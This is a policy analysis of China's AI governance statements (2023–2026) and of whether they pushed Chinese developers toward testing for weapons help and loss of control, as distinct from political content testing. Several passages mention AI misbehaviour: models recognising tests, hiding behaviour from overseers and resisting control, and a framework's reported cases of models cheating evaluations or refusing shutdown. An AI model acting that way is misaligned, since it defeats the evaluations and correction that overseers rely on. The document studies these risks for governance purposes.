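# China's Global AI Governance Initiative and Action Plan and catastrophic-risk testing by Chinese AI developers

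## What catastrophic-risk testing is and how a diplomatic position could bring it about

Between 2023 and 2025 the Chinese government issued three statements on how the world should govern artificial intelligence (AI): the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. They are part of China's international positioning on AI, the stance it presents to foreign audiences through speeches, declarations and new institutions. Over the same years Chinese companies joined the world's leading makers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It is hard to establish whether this positioning led those companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, because much testing happens in private and Chinese officials and foreign readers often mean different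 things by "AI safety".

### Two kinds of test

Catastrophic-risk testing checks whether a model could help someone cause mass harm with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or large cyberattacks, or could escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the second danger "loss of control" and defines it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a body backed by Chinese ministries, similarly describes catastrophic and existential risks as mainly involving loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

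The Virology Capabilities Test is an example of such testing. The model has to troubleshoot laboratory experiments with viruses, and testers compare its score with those of expert virologists. Two American non-profit groups, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, developed the test, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's account of the risk tests on one of its models. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, a model from the American company OpenAI, did better than 94% of the experts. The result matters because people usually gain this kind of knowledge only by working in a laboratory, which a would-be attacker may never have done.

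The same score can support different conclusions about risk. The developer of Code World Model tested it on the 101 text-only questions and found it roughly level with the human experts, but no better than other models that anyone could already download. That result is worrying when the model is compared with the experts, but may not be when the question is how much its release adds to existing danger. The test also measures the risk only indirectly. Law and treaties limit how closely researchers can study weapons work, so they often measure help with similar but harmless procedures, and an attacker would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials. Tests for loss of control look for other abilities, such as hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans alone and resisting attempts to regain control. These tests are harder to run well because models now regularly recognise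 when they are being tested, as Bengio and colleagues report.

Content-security testing, which is different from catastrophic-risk testing, checks whether a model produces output that Chinese rules forbid. Chinese law required it before the first of the three statements appeared. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the evaluations under China's July 2023 regulation on generative AI as aimed mainly at politically sensitive content. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 now sets out the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

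The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values", among them inciting people to subvert state power and harming the national image. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover matters such as trade secrets, privacy, defamation and unreliable advice in sensitive services. Under the method in its appendix, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each type of political or discriminatory content, and updates it every month. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. A third holds at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question.

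None of the 31 items names biological or chemical weapons or loss of control, although "promotion of terrorism or extremism" might cover some dangerous answers. The larger difference is that a content-security test measures how a model usually answers, while a test for weapons help has to measure what the model can do, if possible with its safeguards off, because an attacker will try to get around them. A model that declines every question about viruses could do well on a content-security test and still have the dangerous knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can undo the training that makes them refuse.

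Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" (preventing accidents) and "security" (protecting against deliberate harm), so translators have to choose. CSET's translator used "safety" throughout most of the 2025 standard, although its Chinese drafters had put "security" in their English title. The translator of an earlier document, CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper*, preferred "security". Official usage has also varied. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based safety organisation, notes that the official English text of a major Communist Party decision of July 2024 has "safety" where translations of some earlier documents had "security".

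*Anquan* has a political meaning that the English words "safety" and "security" lack. Hellström's *Security*, a dictionary entry for the China Media Project, explains that in the party's vocabulary state security means consolidating the party's rule and protecting it from threats, and that it includes political security, social stability and information security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives examples from a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the content rules, including one that tests whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power. A Chinese text that calls for "AI *anquan* testing" may therefore mean virology questions, political questions or both, and readers can tell which only from the list of risks that follows.

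### The public bodies and the companies

Four parts of the Chinese state matter most here.

- The foreign ministry presents China's positions abroad and negotiates with other governments.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of AI services, and companies must file a public chatbot with it before launch.
- The industry ministry promotes the sector. Under it sits the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy that writes policy studies and tests models.
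- TC260, which Elmgren and Guest, in *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), describe as a committee within the official national standards body, writes standards for cybersecurity and AI, including the 2025 standard on content.

An institute's name does not show which kind of test it runs. CAICT and two other state-backed institutes have run both kinds, testing for output that hurts the national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues add that the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

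Four of the developers are large internet companies: Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok). The other four are younger firms built around language models. DeepSeek became famous abroad with its R1 model in January 2025, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM series, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up. Several of the eight have customers outside China and models among the largest. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and mentions that Z.ai sells through American cloud services.

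### Four routes from diplomacy to testing

The foreign ministry does not license chatbots, so a diplomatic commitment needs some other way to affect how companies test their models. The most direct way is for the CAC or TC260 to write China's announced position into a regulation or standard, which companies then follow. If this happened, there would be a domestic document, issued after the diplomatic statement, that cites the statement or adopts its wording and requires tests for assistance with weapons or loss of control.

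Similar wording alone would not show that the Initiative influenced China's standards. A 2021 science ministry document called for AI to remain under human control two years before the Initiative. Singer and colleagues trace how a small circle of well-connected scholars carried ideas about catastrophic risk between foreign meetings and Chinese policy, so the same people may have shaped the diplomacy and the standards separately. Companies also help write the rules. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 content standard, so a future requirement to run catastrophic-risk tests could simply formalize what its drafters were already doing.

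Companies might also act without an order, to win the state's favour. A leader's speech shows them what the state values, and a firm that needs licences, computing power or contracts has reason to be seen responding. Evidence of this would be company documents and executives' speeches that repeat a leader's phrases soon after he used them, at firms that no rule yet required to act. Leaders' attention is worth having, and DeepSeek's chief executive was invited to meet the premier and Xi within weeks of R1's release. But he earned the invitations with a strong model, not a safety report, and the leadership was then pressing for AI to spread rapidly. A company could reasonably conclude that speed pleases leaders more than caution. Companies seeking favour also have less reason to run an expensive series of tests if a pledge can win as much approval.

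A third route starts from the state's need for evidence to present abroad. A government that presents itself as a responsible AI power will face questions about what its companies do, and officials may ask those companies or the state institutes for test results. If so, we would expect companies to receive requests before an international event, or English-language results to appear in time for it. Singer and colleagues judge that the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutes launched in February 2025, exists mainly to represent the country in international discussions and did not appear set up to test models itself. Any test results it took abroad would have to come from its member institutes or from companies. Joint publications may not provide such evidence. For example, the World Internet Conference's 2026 study recommends dangerous-capability tests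 before deployment and lists staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax among its contributors, but this does not establish that the four companies run those tests.

Finally, foreign governments, researchers and customers may compare what Chinese officials promise with what Chinese companies do, and use any difference to embarrass them. Alex Colville of the China Media Project tried a version of this in July 2025, days after the Action Plan came out, by questioning Chinese companies' chatbots and comparing their answers with the industry's statements about safety. He was examining political content, but the same method would work for weapons risks. Concordia AI expected that companies expanding abroad might receive independent safety ratings. Evidence of such pressure working would be a criticism or a low rating, followed by a disclosure that answers it. The diplomacy would deserve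 credit only if the critics had relied on China's own statements, since a foreign customer who wants test results from every supplier would ask for them anyway.

### Doing the tests, publishing them and acting on them

Any of these kinds of pressure could change one part of a company's behaviour without changing the others. A company can run tests without publishing the results, so a lack of published results is weak evidence that it ran none. Concordia AI found so little public information on internal practice at Chinese companies that its review for 2024 concentrated on their pledges and their leaders' remarks. Companies can also have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of where a model helps with a pathogen would be useful to an attacker, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers report biological and chemical results in varying detail or withhold them altogether.

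Developers vary in how much they publish about their tests. A statement that a model "underwent safety evaluation" gives readers almost no information, especially when it is translated from Chinese, in which the phrase may refer to political content. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model, is an example of fuller publication. It has separate parts on biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, as well as on tests by outside firms.

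Acting on the results means that a bad score changes what the company does. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards after tests set off an early warning or failed to rule out that the models could give serious help with weapons. The safeguards included filters that block harmful questions and answers. An open-weight developer has fewer such options, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, delay the release or keep the weights private, but it has to decide before release because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Testing thoroughly and publishing everything meets the demand for openness, but it doesn't make anyone safer if the company releases the model whatever the score.

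### Telling cause from coincidence

If a company starts testing for catastrophic risks after a Chinese statement, the statement's counterfactual impact is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done if China had never issued the statement. For example, suppose a town council announces at a conference that food sellers ought to give clear allergy information, and a month later a bakery begins to label its bread. If the supermarket that buys most of the bread had already demanded labels, the bakery would have added them anyway, and the announcement had no impact. The announcement did have some impact if it led the bakery to add labels six months sooner than it otherwise would have.

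Nobody can observe what would have happened without the announcement, so researchers look for traces that one explanation predicts and others do not. Political scientists call this process tracing, and two of its tests are useful here. A hoop test is one that a true explanation must pass. If the council's announcement caused the labels, the baker must have heard of it before ordering them. An order dated a week before the announcement would rule out that explanation, but a later date would prove little, because every baker in town had heard by then. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would strongly support an explanation but whose absence would hardly count against it. An example is an email in which the baker tells the printer to hurry "because of what the council said", since most bakers never write such things down.

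Each test can shift the probability much more in one direction than in the other, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the announcement caused the labels. For the hoop test, suppose the baker would have known of the announcement beforehand in 95% of cases if the explanation is true and in 60% if it is false. Passing the test raises the probability to about 61%, and failing it lowers the probability to about 11%. For the second test, suppose a telling email would turn up in 20% of cases if the explanation is true and in 1% if it is false. Starting again from 50%, finding one raises the probability to about 95%, while searching and finding nothing lowers it only to about 45%.

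The most obvious hoop test for the Chinese statements is whether a company began or extended its tests after it learned of the position. It may have learned somewhat before the public announcement, since officials sometimes consult large companies in advance. A smoking gun would be a ministry's letter asking a developer for its biological-risk results to present at a summit, or an internal memo that gives the Action Plan as the reason for a new round of tests. Such documents rarely become public in China, so their absence from the public record should lower the estimate only a little.

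## What the Chinese statements say about testing

All four routes depend on the statements containing something that a regulator, a company or a critic could act on. All three statements call for AI testing, but only briefly, and the wording changed between 2023 and 2025 in ways that affect how much pressure it could put on a developer.

### Who issued the statements, where and to whom

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the opening of the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing for governments that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The full English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), contains 11 proposals. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from the same day, condenses them to five core components, one of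 which is a testing system.

The day before China released the Initiative, the United States tightened its controls on exports of AI chips to China. Two weeks after the release, Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies discussed the dangers of the most advanced models. The Initiative gave China its own position to take to the summit. It also responds to the United States, without naming it, by objecting to "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that keep other countries from developing AI.

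Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, then asked the UN Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative under five items on the General Assembly's agenda, including one on the convention that bans biological weapons. China's diplomats evidently saw some connection between AI and that treaty, but the letter does not explain it, and the Initiative never mentions biological weapons.

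The Declaration came out in July 2024 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (WAIC). About six weeks earlier, developers from several countries had promised at a summit in Seoul to set risk thresholds for their most capable models. The English text, Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), ends by inviting "positive responses" from governments, scientists and industry around the world. It uses phrases such as "we agree" and "we decide" but lists no signatories, so a critic who wanted to hold someone to it would first have to establish who had agreed to it.

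The Action Plan has a similar problem. WAIC published it on 26 July 2025, a few days after the White House released its own AI plan, according to the American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). Premier Li Qiang opened the conference by saying that wider agreement was urgently needed on how to balance development and security, SpaceDaily reported. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to Geopolitechs (2025). In *A new paradigm*, a commentary for the state-run China Daily, Liu (2025) described the Action Plan as the joint work of China and "global partners", but the official text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), does not identify those partners.

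Therefore, only the Initiative is clearly China's own commitment. China sponsored the two later documents and takes credit for them abroad, but because of their form, an official could say that they express the view of a conference rather than China's.

### The testing clauses compared

The three statements contain six passages on testing or safety assessment.

| Passage | Who should act | What they should do | Which risks | Deadline or duty to publish |
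|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, fifth proposal | "We" (all countries); "R&D entities" | Countries promote a testing system based on risk levels; developers keep AI under human control and make it traceable | Loss of human control; otherwise unspecified | Neither |
| Declaration, part 2 | Countries, "in light of their national conditions"; industry | Countries set up a testing system based on risk levels; industry adopts norms of self-discipline | Unspecified | Neither |
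| Declaration, part 3 | "We", with international organisations and professional institutes | Share policies and practices for testing, assessment and certification | Unspecified | Neither |
| Action Plan, point 9 | Public sector | Assess the safety of AI used in services such as healthcare and transport | Unspecified | "Regularly"; no duty to publish |
| Action Plan, point 10 | "All parties" | Assess risks, build a risk testing system, share information and prepare for emergencies | "AI safety risks and threats", misuse, data security | "Timely"; information to be shared, but recipients not named |
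| Action Plan, point 12 | Leading AI countries | Build platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments | Unspecified | Neither |

The Initiative calls for a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Under such a system, regulators sort AI products by how dangerous they are and examine the most dangerous ones most closely. If they measure danger by the number of users, a popular chatbot that might spread political rumours would rank highest, and they would test its content. They could instead rank products by the worst harm each could do, which would put a little-used model with expert knowledge of viruses at the top and lead them to test whether it could help with weapons. The Initiative does not define the levels, so either system would satisfy it.

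The Initiative's next sentence says that "R&D entities" should make AI more explainable and predictable and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is the closest any sentence in the three statements comes to a request that companies guard against loss of control. The spokesperson left this sentence out of the five-part summary, and it does not require companies to test for loss of control.

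The Declaration repeats the Initiative's phrase about risk levels but weakens "should" to "encourage", and it adds that each country may set up the system "in light of their national conditions". A government could use those words to justify almost any choice of tests, including continuing to test only for forbidden content. The Declaration also replaces the sentence about developers with a recommendation for "self-discipline norms for the industry", meaning codes that companies write for themselves. This is still a kind of request to companies, and they may find it attractive, since a company that helps write its own code can decide how demanding it is.

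Point 10 of the Action Plan again calls for a "risk testing and evaluation system". It drops the phrase "based on AI risk levels", but the same sentence recommends "categorized and tiered management", which is much the same idea. Some of these differences may come from translation. More importantly, the Action Plan now also calls for countries to share information about AI risks and threats and to prepare for emergencies.

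Sharing threat information is an established practice in cybersecurity, where a bank that discovers a new kind of attack warns other banks. In AI, it could mean that a laboratory tells others when its model gives useful advice on growing a pathogen. Someone would have to test the model to find this out, so the Action Plan's language on sharing threat information is the most promising in the three statements for catastrophic-risk testing. But the plan doesn't specify who should share what with whom, so two governments could fulfil it by exchanging reports of data leaks.

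### Mutual recognition of safety assessments

Point 12 of the Action Plan encourages leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, countries accept the results of each other's tests. For example, a hospital authority in Kenya that wanted to use a Chinese model could rely on a certificate from a Chinese testing institute, and the developer would not have to test the model again in Kenya.

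Before Kenya agreed to this, its officials would want to know what the Chinese institute had tested, how it had tested it and what it had found. Developers with customers abroad would then have a commercial reason to produce assessments that foreigners can read and check. If the officials asked about biological risks, the developers would have a reason to test for those too.

The clause's placement makes this outcome less likely. Point 12 is about building capacity in developing countries, and it lists mutual recognition alongside joint laboratories, training programmes and events that match suppliers with buyers. Its purpose there is to help countries adopt AI. A government short of computing power and trained staff may care most about whether a model works in its own language and protects patients' data. A platform built for such governments could run for years without testing for weapons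 risks.

### What the drafters left out

None of the three statements mentions a biological, chemical or nuclear danger. Their only biological term is "biodiversity", which all three list among the things AI could help to protect. The Initiative and the Declaration come closest to discussing weapons. Both express concern about terrorists, extremists and organised criminals misusing AI, and the Initiative also calls for prudence with military AI. The statements cover cyberattacks slightly more directly, since the Declaration includes a promise to prevent "hacking and malware applications".

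China did not object in principle to naming such dangers. Two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, it signed a joint declaration at Bletchley that singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The Action Plan is also specific on other subjects, including low-power chips, water efficiency standards and the documentation programmers need to connect software to a model. Its audience may explain why it does not list dangerous capabilities, since governments that came to hear about access to AI had little reason to ask for such a list.

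The statements also set no thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a release. Without one, a developer could find in testing that its model gives serious help with a pathogen and release it anyway, and nobody could show that the developer had broken a rule.

Neither the Global AI Governance Initiative nor the Action Plan calls for test results to be published or names a body that could check whether testing takes place or penalise a company that skips it. Weak enforcement is normal in declarations of this kind, which seldom bind even the governments that issue them. A duty to publish would have been easier to include, because it needs no enforcement agency, and it would have given foreign readers published results to look for.

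Safety also takes up a modest and shrinking share of the texts. One way to measure this is to classify each of the Initiative's 11 proposals, the Declaration's 19 paragraphs under numbered headings and the Action Plan's 13 points by its main subject. "Safety" here covers misuse, the security of AI systems, testing and human control, but not development, sovereignty, access, data protection, discrimination or ethics.

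- In the Initiative, three of the 11 proposals qualify (27%): those on misuse, on testing and human control, and on using technology to prevent AI risks.
- In the Declaration, four of the 19 paragraphs qualify (21%). They deal with regulation and testing, cybersecurity, terrorist and criminal misuse, and the sharing of testing practices.
- In the Action Plan, only point 10 qualifies, one of 13 (8%). Point 9 includes safety assessments, but its main subject is the use of AI in public services.

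A broader count that also includes data protection, discrimination and ethics gives six of 11, six of 19 and still one of 13. Point 10 is the longest in the Action Plan, so it makes up a larger share by words, about 12%. The share declines on either count, mainly because the Action Plan has separate points on infrastructure, data, energy, industry and open-source software. Share of text is a crude measure of importance, because a single requirement with a deadline and a penalty would have done more for testing than many paragraphs of encouragement.

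### Xi's speech in July 2026

Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time in July 2026. China and the United States were then preparing for their first government-level talks on AI under President Trump. Xi's foreign audience included the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

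Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, made four main points, including that AI must be "secure and controllable". He asked for laws and "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he urged governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, called this his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI.

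The Chinese text, Xi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), uses *shikong*, the ordinary word for something getting out of control. Xi gave no example, so it is hard to tell whether he meant a model that escapes its operators or a technology that develops faster than its regulation. The official translation also shows again how broad the word *anquan* is, since the translator rendered it as "secure" in one place and as "safety and security" in another.

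Xi did not mention testing. The measures he listed apply mostly once a system is in use, whereas tests of whether a model could help people build weapons or escape human control are most valuable before release. A Chinese regulator might well read "technological monitoring" to include such tests. But monitoring models in use is of little help with open-weight models, because the developer usually cannot see what people do with their copies.

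His promises to developing countries were far more exact. Over five years China would provide 5,000 training places, build AI application centres with six regional organisations and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. In October 2026 China published a progress report on the capacity-building plan it had launched two years earlier, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026). Foreign minister Wang Yi repeated at the same forum that AI must stay under human control. Anyone can check in 2031 whether China provided the 5,000 places, but there is no comparable figure for judging the promise about human control.

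### The Chair's Statement and the "global leading AI enterprises"

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) also issued a 15-point Chair's Statement in its own name. A chair's statement lets the host sum up a meeting without asking the participants to sign anything. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) dates its release to Friday 17 July, the first of the conference's four days, so the hosts must have written most of it in advance. The statement is therefore better evidence of what China wanted to put on record than of what the participants agreed.

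Three of the statement's points deal with the safety of AI systems. Point 7 closely follows Xi's speech in covering monitoring, risk warning, emergency response and human control. It keeps the phrase "tiered and category-based management" from the 2023 Initiative but drops the testing system that the Initiative mentioned alongside it. No other part of the statement covers testing AI models. Point 9 calls for clear limits on what AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) may decide, and for ways to trace their behaviour and raise an alarm.

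Point 8 is the most specific passage about developers in any of the documents. It begins with the threat that advances in frontier AI pose to critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It then says that "global leading AI enterprises" should develop their models prudently, equip them with "necessary guardrails", deploy them safely and guard against systemic risks.

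The drafters probably had American companies in mind. DigiChina describes an exchange of "tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models" between the two countries before the conference, and point 8 is mainly about cyber risks. In his speech, Xi had also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, which many understood as a complaint about the US government.

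However, the wording also applies to Chinese companies. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) described China that same day as "a global leader in AI development", and Moonshot AI timed the announcement of its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. Chinese officials could hardly present Chinese companies as world leaders and then exempt them from a demand on "global leading AI enterprises". The drafters most likely aimed the sentence mainly at American firms and accepted that it would cover Chinese ones too.

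Chinese developers can still easily meet the wording of point 8, since they already train their models to refuse forbidden questions. A careful company would test whether its guardrails hold against someone trying to get advice on a pathogen, but the statement doesn't require this. It also doesn't specify how guardrails can work on open-weight models, from which users can remove them, while point 3 encourages open-source development and respect for companies' "independent choices".

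A week later, on 24 July, China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group, whose members include the United States. The statement issued there did link open-source models to safety. APEC (2026) encouraged members to support open-source models that use strong safeguards during development and deployment. Like the earlier statements, it only encouraged governments to act, and it did not specify any test.

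### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li proposed in 2025, is the largest institutional result of China's AI diplomacy. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed.

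Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. WAICO does build on the Initiative, but in that document China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, and WAICO is separate from the UN. The UN has started its own forum. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

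WAICO could matter for testing if it asked its members for test results or ran tests itself, but its founding agreement does not list testing among its functions. Magliveras, a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article (Magliveras, 2026). WAICO's purposes include addressing AI risks together and promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Its functions are more practical: matching supply with demand, building capacity, coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards, supporting open-source development, and working with the UN and other organisations. The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI.

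The agreement allows WAICO's Council, on which the member states sit, to create subsidiary bodies, so the Council could set up a testing group later. WAICO's work on technical standards could also expand to include standards for dangerous capabilities. The Council decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Companies may contribute money if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's work. If WAICO ever assessed models, that provision would need scrutiny, since the models' developers could be among its donors.

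WAICO's early record suggests a focus on access. The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) approved the agreement establishing the organization on 6 November. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify it, that the number of founding members had risen to 38 and that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

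The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives the effective date as 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it may have confused the two. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to models and computing power, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. One member's requests are weak evidence of what the others want, but they fit China's announced priorities.

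### Which routes the texts could start

The statements offer a clearer starting point for rule-making than for any other route, because all three call for a testing system, which governments, not companies, set up. An official at the CAC or TC260 who wanted to require catastrophic-risk tests could cite the Initiative and claim Xi's authority for the idea. The same official could also cite it to justify leaving the existing tests alone, because its testing clause may partly describe what China was already doing. China's rules of July 2023 had already led to content-security testing three months before Xi spoke.

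The 2026 speech is the most useful statement for companies seeking the state's favour, because Xi delivered it in person to an audience that included many of them and used a phrase they could repeat. The Initiative's sentence about developers and the Declaration's recommendation of industry self-discipline had given them similar opportunities, but a company could respond to all three with only a pledge.

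Officials who needed evidence to present abroad could cite the Declaration's clause on sharing testing practices or points 10 and 12 of the Action Plan. This would work only if somebody abroad asked for the results. WAICO's members have not given it the task of asking, and the governments most likely to ask about biological risks or loss of control have not joined it.

Foreign critics have gained the most from the 2026 texts. Guardrails are easier to check than a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", because nobody has defined the levels and it is therefore hard to show that a company has fallen short. With access to a Chinese model, an outside researcher can test its guardrails without the company's cooperation by asking dangerous questions, trying to get round its refusals and comparing the results with what China asked of leading companies in point 8.

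None of this can show that the statements changed what any developer did. Their wording would be the same if every company had ignored them or had been testing for weapons risks since 2022. Domestic rules may also have influenced the statements, with diplomats borrowing language that regulators were already drafting. The clauses are so broad that even full compliance would reveal little. A government whose developers tested only for forbidden content could truthfully claim to have built the kind of testing system that all three statements recommend.

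## How the statements entered domestic policy

Within about two weeks of Xi's announcement, the CAC took a first step towards bringing the Initiative into domestic standards. TC260 held its second standards week of the year on 1–4 November 2023, the week of the Bletchley summit. Gao Lin, director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed there that the Initiative serve as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

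Gao was speaking to the people who write the standards, so his remark is direct evidence that the regulator wanted a diplomatic text to influence domestic rules. It is weaker evidence that he had testing in mind. His other three proposals were to make the Initiative part of international exchanges, discuss it at major events and promote it on various platforms, so a listener could have concluded that his main aim was publicity.

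Developers already had binding duties by then. Ng's *AI Policy in China* describes Chinese AI policy as a range from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The filing and content assessment that public chatbots have had to pass since 2023 are at the binding end. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) calls control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Newer rules continue the pattern. Since July 2026, any platform that hosts companion chatbots with more than 100,000 monthly users has had to send the local CAC office a security assessment, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI. If the diplomacy had led regulators to require catastrophic-risk tests, this filing process would be the obvious place to add them, perhaps as questions about pathogens alongside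 those about subversion.

### TC260's three frameworks

TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, ten months after Gao's remarks. According to a passage in version 2.0 that Sheehan and Singer quote, the purpose of version 1.0 was to implement the Initiative. The CAC's notice on version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, gives the same reason.

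Version 1.0 already named both main kinds of catastrophic risk. According to Geopolitechs, it included the danger that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons. According to NDTV's *Explained*, which carries a Reuters report, the drafters also could not rule out a loss of control in which a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

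The passage on weapons in TC260's framework can't have come from the Initiative, which doesn't mention such weapons. TC260 could have taken the biological danger from the Bletchley declaration, which China had signed, or from research by Chinese and foreign scientists. The loss-of-control scenario is closer to the Initiative's sentence about keeping AI under human control, but it is much more detailed. So the Initiative may have given TC260 a reason to write the framework, while other sources supplied much of the content that would matter for catastrophic-risk testing.

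Version 2.0, from September 2025, gives developers more guidance. According to Sheehan and Singer, it recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training, and building "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. A developer could do both without measuring its model's capabilities, although only a test would show whether removing the data had worked. The framework also recommends an "AI safety assessment system". For open-weight models, it proposes better assessment of how flaws spread from a base model to versions built on it. Sheehan and Singer find this proposal unsatisfying because it does little about criminals who retrain a model for harmful purposes.

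The Initiative's testing clause is most clearly reflected in how version 2.0 grades risk. The Initiative called for testing based on "AI risk levels" without defining them. Version 2.0 grades AI systems by how intelligent they are, what people use them for and how widely. Ten days after its release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. A little-used model with expert knowledge of viruses might score high only on intelligence, so its grade would depend on how much weight the drafters gave that factor.

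TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a more immediate problem than the two earlier versions, which described such dangers as future scenarios. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, as models learn and improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether it will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. But the new version also names promoting AI innovation and development as the first priority.

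OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, reports that version 3.0 of the framework discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down, and sorts risks into five grades. It also finds China's diplomatic positions in the text, which lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls among AI's inherent safety risks and respect for national sovereignty among the principles of trustworthy AI. The Initiative had made similar points about sovereignty and coercive measures. On this account, China's diplomatic language is easier to recognise in the framework's passages on foreign pressure than in any that would lead a developer to test for weapons risks.

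None of the frameworks binds companies. Sheehan and Singer compared version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards institute NIST, but they expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use, because the previous version had already led to domestic standards and the CAC released the new one at a domestic cybersecurity week, a week before a UN meeting where it could have had a foreign audience. The official English translation and the reference to the Initiative, however, suggested that it was meant for foreigners.

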